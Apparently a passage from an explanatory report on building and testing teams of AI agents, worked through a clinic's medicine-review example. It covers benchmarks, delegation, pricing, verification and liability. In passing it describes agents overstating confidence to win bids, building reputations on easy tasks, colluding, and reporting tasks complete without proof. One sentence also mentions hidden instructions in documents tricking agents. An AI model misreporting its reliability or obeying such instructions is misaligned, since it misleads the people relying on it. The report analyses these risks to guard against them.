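| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, but there was a large gain in finance and there were large losses in Minecraft. A financial question divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three actions in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although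 the recipe was instantly available and every agent could see the inventory. The messages between them took effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain. This threshold is a rough guide. On office tasks, where the single agent was well above it, a team of agents that communicated directly with each other reached 66.4%. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out configurations, though it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of them. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

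This study reports that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often teams failed. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0% compared with 53.4%).

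The study varied how agents communicated, not what they specialised in, so it may understate what a team of real specialists can do. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use an economic model to show why specialists are different. Suppose a firm needs both coding and writing, and its competence is

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

where $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are its members' average skills at each. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8, and so does a team of identical coders. Pairing coders with writers whose skills are 1 and 9 raises both averages to 5, and competence to 5. The model also includes a cost of coordination that eventually outweighs the gains from adding members. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why results from teams of similar agents don't settle the matter for a clinic whose specialist knows things the generalist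 doesn't.

### How much time a team can save

A team may be worth using because it is faster, even if it is no more accurate. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster. If a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel and $s$ agents share that part equally, the job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.7 when half of it is.

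*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five identical agents on coding jobs. Each job had twenty parts, assigned in advance to keep coordination simple, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier parts. Adding agents helped most when the parts were mostly independent and hardly helped when they were mostly dependent. Even the most parallel jobs typically ran only 2.19 times as fast as with one agent. This was significantly below the limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents came close to it.

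Suppose the medicine review has four parts that each take two minutes. The interaction check needs the drug list, and the summary needs the results of the other three parts, but the guideline search needs only the name of the operation. Running that search alongside the other work cuts the review from eight minutes to six. Adding more agents can't shorten it further, because the remaining parts must run in order.

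More agents also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept growing. The best number of agents for another kind of job could be quite different.

### How errors compound

Suppose a job has ten steps, each step depends on the one before, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, the whole job succeeds with probability $r^{10}$. This is 82% when each step is 98% reliable, and 60% when each step is 95% reliable.

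A single agent doing all ten steps faces the same problem, but a team also has handovers that can fail. If the work changes hands four times and each handover is 98% reliable, the chance of success falls from 82% to $0.98^{14}$, or 75%. If specialists halved the error rate, making each of the ten steps 99% reliable, the team's chance of success would rise to 83%, slightly better than the single agent's.

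Checks between steps can make a bigger difference. Suppose each step is 95% reliable, a check catches 80% of the bad results, and the agent then gets one more try with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 98.8\%$ of the time, and ten steps succeed 89% of the time instead of 60%. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the check never rejects good work, and because an agent that failed on a hard case will probably fail again.

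The calculation can also be too pessimistic. If all ten steps fail on the same 5% of jobs, the chain still succeeds 95% of the time. Although shared errors make a vote less useful, they make a chain more reliable than calculated.

### What goes wrong in practice

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied how teams of language models fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes their data as 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group comes from the design of the system, such as unclear roles. The second arises between agents, for example when one withholds information or fails to ask for clarification. The third covers verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

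Imas and colleagues cite this work as reporting failures on 41–87% of tasks. These rates are high, but they depend on the frameworks and tasks tested. Without single-agent results on the same tasks, we can't tell how many of the failures came from working as a team. The counts of each kind of failure may also be inaccurate, because a language model labelled the full set of runs. *AgenTracer* (2025) puts the number of manually annotated records at 200.

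An earlier version of the study tested clearer agent roles and better orchestration, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports weren't enough. Cemri and colleagues also argued, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models alone won't remove every kind of failure. Kim and colleagues, however, found that more capable models performed better in every team structure. Both can be true, since a better model makes fewer mistakes of its own but still can't use information it was never given.

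### Splitting the job by what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for handing work from one agent to another, covering steps from dividing the job to recovering from failure. The framework draws on research about human organisations and is untested.

Two properties of a task matter most in deciding how to delegate it. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. An agent can test a piece of code automatically, but judging open-ended research takes an expert. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effects. A draft email is reversible and a sent one isn't. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a job until someone can check each part with the means available, which they call contract-first decomposition. In the medicine review, that might give:

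| Part | How to check it | Can the clinic undo it? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the patient's drugs | Compare with pharmacy records | Yes | An agent |
| Find dangerous interactions | Look up pairs in a database | Yes, until someone acts on the result | The specialist |
| Decide whether to delay surgery | Ask another doctor | Only partly | A doctor |
| Tell her to stop her blood thinner | Ask a doctor beforehand | Not once she has missed doses | An agent, after a doctor approves |

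Even when each part is easy to check, the parts together may miss some of the job. The specialist could correctly find no dangerous interactions among the patient's current drugs, while no agent checks those drugs against the anaesthetic. The orchestrator therefore needs to check both that each part is right and that the parts cover the whole job.

Negotiating, supervising and verifying also take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some tasks are too short, routine and harmless to be worth this effort, and that an agent should do them itself.

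### Finding agents and testing their claims

The orchestrator next needs to know which agents are available and what they can do. Agent2Agent, a standard from Google for communication between agents, provides this information in agent cards. Each card is a machine-readable file listing an agent's capabilities, its prices and who can verify its work. An orchestrator can read many cards and choose agents whose listed skills fit the parts of the job.

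A card makes an agent easy to find but doesn't prove that it is any good. "Checks drug interactions" could describe a system with a curated database or a general model with a one-line role instruction. The claim might also have been true when the developer wrote the card but false after the agent's latest update. Agent2Agent doesn't verify the agent's work either. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, when an agent marks a task as complete, the protocol accepts this without requiring further proof.

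Digital certificates from a trusted tester would be better evidence, if the tests resemble the clinic's work. The clinic can also send each candidate some questions from its private test set.

### Why the most confident bidder is a poor choice

Tomašev and colleagues expect that central registries won't scale and prefer markets in which agents bid for work, much like the contract net. If each bid includes a probability of success and the job goes to the agent with the highest, that probability is likely to be too high, even when no agent is lying.

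Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time but estimate their own accuracy with random error, so each is equally likely to claim 70% or 90%. Their claims are right on average. But at least one agent claims 90% in three cases out of four, so the average winning claim is 85%. With ten such bidders, it is almost exactly 90%. The winner is still right only 80% of the time, so the clinic should expect it to fall short of its claim, and by more as the number of bidders grows. If some bidders are consistently overconfident, as earlier tests suggest many agents are, they will also win work from more accurate rivals.

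A natural remedy is to pay agents with a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier penalty that developers use in training. Suppose that an agent claiming probability $q$ receives

$$100\,\bigl[1 - (q-a)^2\bigr]$$

where $a$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. The generalist, which is right 80% of the time on drug questions, would expect 84 if it claimed 80%. If it claimed 93%, it would expect only 82.3. It therefore has a reason to be honest if it is going to get the work anyway.

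Now suppose the clinic gives the work to the higher bidder and pays only the winner. The specialist honestly claims 92%. If the generalist is honest too, it loses and receives nothing. If it claims 93%, it wins, and its expected payment is 82.3 after the scoring rule deducts 1.7 for the exaggeration. The clinic then gets an agent that is right 80% of the time instead of 92%.

The clinic can fix this by basing the winner's payment on the loser's claim. The winner receives 100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, but in either case pays 100 times the probability that its rival claimed:

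| Payment rule | Generalist claims 80% and loses | Generalist claims 93% and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule, paid to the winner only | 0 | 82.3 |
| 100 if right, minus 100 × the rival's claim | 0 | 80 − 92 = −12 |

Under the new rule, an agent gains on average from winning only if it is more accurate than its rival claims to be. Its own claim determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The specialist expects to earn 12 against an honest rival that is 80% accurate.

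This rule works only if the clinic eventually learns which answers were right and the agents put down deposits to cover their losses. As written, it also ignores differences in what the work costs each agent, and it fails if the bidders collude. An agent that mistakenly rates itself 95% accurate can still win too often, but its owner would lose money and so have a reason to correct it.

### Reputation

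An agent's record of past work should be better evidence than its claims, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent might build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of easy drug questions right and 60% of hard ones. If 90 of its last 100 questions were easy, it will have answered about 95% correctly, which looks better than the specialist's 92%. The orchestrator should therefore compare agents on similar questions. A clinic that assigns some questions at random can also see how agents do on those they would have avoided.

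Customers can damage an agent's reputation by falsely reporting failures, and one owner can create many agents that praise each other. An owner might also earn a good reputation with one model and then replace it with another. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose linking an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of its model and a record of its normal behaviour. A change in either would prompt a new check. This could catch a swapped model, but honest developers also update their models, so the clinic would still have to retest the agent to find out whether its old record applies.

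### Agreeing terms and passing on the facts

Before work starts, the orchestrator and the chosen agent should agree on what counts as a finished result, how someone will check it, what data the agent may use and when it must report back. An agent that misunderstands the job at this point can still do exactly what the orchestrator asked.

Tomašev and colleagues use the idea of an authority gradient, borrowed from research on human organisations, to explain why delegation between AI agents can fail. An authority gradient is a large difference in status or ability that makes people communicate badly. The term comes from aviation, where a junior crew member may not challenge a captain's mistake. Similarly, a capable orchestrator could overestimate another agent's knowledge and give it vague instructions. The other agent, trained to be agreeable and follow instructions, may accept a task that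 it should question.

The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. For current AI systems, it includes nearly everything that their safety training doesn't forbid. Suppose a surgeon asks whether a patient's medicines are safe for the operation. The orchestrator shortens this to "check these drugs for interactions", and the specialist checks them only against each other. The instruction was neither forbidden nor obviously wrong, so the specialist followed it, and the surgeon's question went unanswered. In a longer chain of agents, a small change in meaning has more chances to become a large one.

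As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. If agents ask too often, people will start approving requests without reading them, so agents should ask only when uncertainty or the stakes are high. Whenever a request mentions surgery, for example, the specialist might be required to ask what the check is for.

The orchestrator also has to decide how much information to pass on. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four faults at handover: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. In the medicine review, a data gap would be leaving out that the antibiotic is a cream. Referential drift could mean that "the blood thinner" comes to refer to a different drug after a prescription changes. Signal corruption would be a summary that changes a 5 mg dose to 50 mg, and a capability gap would be a specialist receiving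 a scanned chart it can't read.

Giving the specialist the full patient record avoids many gaps but exposes private information and may bury the relevant facts. A short summary reveals less and is easier to read, but it may omit facts the specialist needs. A form with fields for each drug's name, dose and route, plus a link to the original note, is a reasonable compromise because the specialist can look up anything that seems odd. Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of one AI model could avoid the problem by passing their complete working state to each other. Specialists from different developers usually couldn't do this, so they would still depend on messages.

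### Checking the results

*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that teams of agents often finish a faulty run without producing any error message. If a drug list is missing one drug, for example, every later agent can still use it without difficulty.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had supplied any real evidence. In the clinic, the agent that writes the summary could make the same mistake if it treated "no interactions found" as reassuring when the specialist had received an empty drug list. The specialist should therefore report how many drugs it checked as well as what it found.

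Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify work:

- The orchestrator can inspect the result itself, for example by running tests on code.
- An outside auditor can inspect it when the orchestrator lacks the skill or the access.
- A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data.
- Several agents can judge the result, with a reward for those in the majority.

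A specialist agent can prove cryptographically that it ran its model correctly and still be wrong about drug interactions, because the proof doesn't show that the model is accurate. A majority vote among judges fails when they share an error, so a separate database is a better check on drug interactions.

Producing several answers doesn't help unless the system can identify the right one. When Li and colleagues had agents attempt a task several times, the agents were more likely to get it right at least once, but they often failed to choose the correct attempt. The clinic should test its checker separately by giving it a mix of good results and results with deliberate mistakes, and counting how many of each it accepts.

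Someone must also check the final summary against the original request. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can result from interactions between components that each work as designed. With the surgeon's question, the extraction and the interaction check could both pass their own tests even though no agent had considered the anaesthetic. Only a comparison with the original request would reveal the omission.

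### Recovering from failure

When a check fails or an agent stops responding, the orchestrator can retry the same agent, assign the work to another agent or divide the job differently. Tomašev and colleagues would automate more of this when the agents' actions can be undone. If the specialist crashes halfway through its check, the orchestrator can send the list to a backup. If an agent has already told the patient to stop her blood thinner, the system should halt and alert a doctor. The clinic can make recovery easier by delaying every irreversible action until all the results have passed their checks.

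Agents should also save their progress so that a replacement doesn't have to start again. With automatic reassignment, however, two barely qualified agents might keep passing a task back and forth, or one failure might set off a wave of reassignments that overloads other agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and rising fees to prevent this. For a clinic, a limit of two attempts before a person takes over would be enough.

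To prevent a repeat of the failure, the clinic has to find out where it began. The last agent to handle a result often isn't the one that introduced the error. One approach is to replay the job with a single step corrected. If restoring the missing drug to the list makes the final summary right, the extraction caused the failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes how *AgenTracer* used such replays, along with deliberately inserted faults, to train a model that locates the responsible agent and step. Diagnosis by AI judges is still unreliable. *MAESTRO* found that judges given the same results disagreed about the cause of failure.

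### Who answers for an error

After the failed step is found, the parties must still settle who is responsible for the harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts, so that an agent that accepts a task remains responsible for any part it subcontracts. Suppose the clinic's orchestrator hires a company's medicine-review agent, which hires the drug specialist from a third party. The clinic would hold the review company responsible for the whole review, including the specialist's part, and the company could then seek compensation from the specialist's provider.

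This gives each party a reason to check the work it buys. The review agent would send the clinic its own results, along with a signed statement that it had verified the specialist's results. The clinic would then check the review and assess whether the review agent is good at verifying others' work.

The longer the chain of agents, the harder it is for the person at the start to know what they have authorised. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human to renew its authority. They also warn against placing a person in the chain merely to take the blame. A doctor who has ten seconds to approve a forty-page review has no real control over it. Since an AI agent has no legal personhood, as Ramil and colleagues note, any liability it "accepts" has to fall on a person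 or company.

Ordinary access systems record too little to support this. OAuth, a common standard, lets a user give an application a token that permits certain actions for a limited time. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed when it is issued, while agents may invent actions nobody listed in advance. OAuth also wasn't designed for agents that delegate to other agents, which would require several nested tokens.

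Recent proposals would keep more detailed records:

| What the system records | What an investigator could learn | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Whether a person or an agent acted | Ibrahim and Li; Ramil and colleagues |
| The full chain of delegation | Who gave authority to whom | Ibrahim and Li; Tomašev and colleagues |
| The scope, expiry and conditions of each permission | Whether the agent had authority at that moment | Ibrahim and Li; Ramil and colleagues |
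| A fingerprint of the model | Whether it was the model that the clinic approved | Ramil and colleagues |
| Signed reports of completed work | Who checked the result | Tomašev and colleagues |

In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, permissions can only narrow as they pass down the chain. If the clinic allows the orchestrator to read one patient's record for an hour, the orchestrator could let the specialist read only her drug list for a minute. This also limits the damage if hidden instructions in a document trick an agent. They prove that their rules behave as intended and measure how much the rules slow down a permission system, but they use large synthetic examples, which can't show whether an organisation would set the permissions sensibly.

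A record of permissions also explains only part of an error. If the extraction agent misses a drug, the log may show that every agent had valid authority and stayed within it. To see where the drug was lost, the clinic also needs the agents' messages and intermediate results. It also needs a record of who approved the extraction agent and on what evidence.

### The acceptance test

Before using the team, the clinic should test it on complete jobs, because testing each specialist separately would miss handover failures. It should also run the best single agent on the same jobs, at equal cost, to see whether the team is worth assembling.

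Equal cost means counting every token, including the orchestrator's messages, the checks and the retries. Kim and colleagues estimate that their teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent at matched performance. The single agent should be allowed to use the same budget for longer reasoning, a second attempt or a final check. It shouldn't have to use it all, because Li and colleagues found that agents forced to keep working often stopped improving and sometimes abandoned correct answers.

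The clinic should also test one general agent that can call the drug specialist as a tool. If this does as well as the full team, the benefit comes from the specialist's knowledge, and the rest of the team adds nothing. The clinic can choose requests and graders as it did when comparing single systems, but it should include some requests with missing notes or unusual drugs. A review should count as correct only if it contains every important drug and every dangerous interaction.

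Only the jobs that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. Suppose that, out of 200 reviews, there are 30 that only the team gets right and 18 that only the single agent gets right. The team is ahead by 12, but the margin of error is about 14, so the clinic can't be confident that the team is better. It should run more reviews before paying for the full team. In the meantime, it can use the single agent and call the specialist only for the interaction check.
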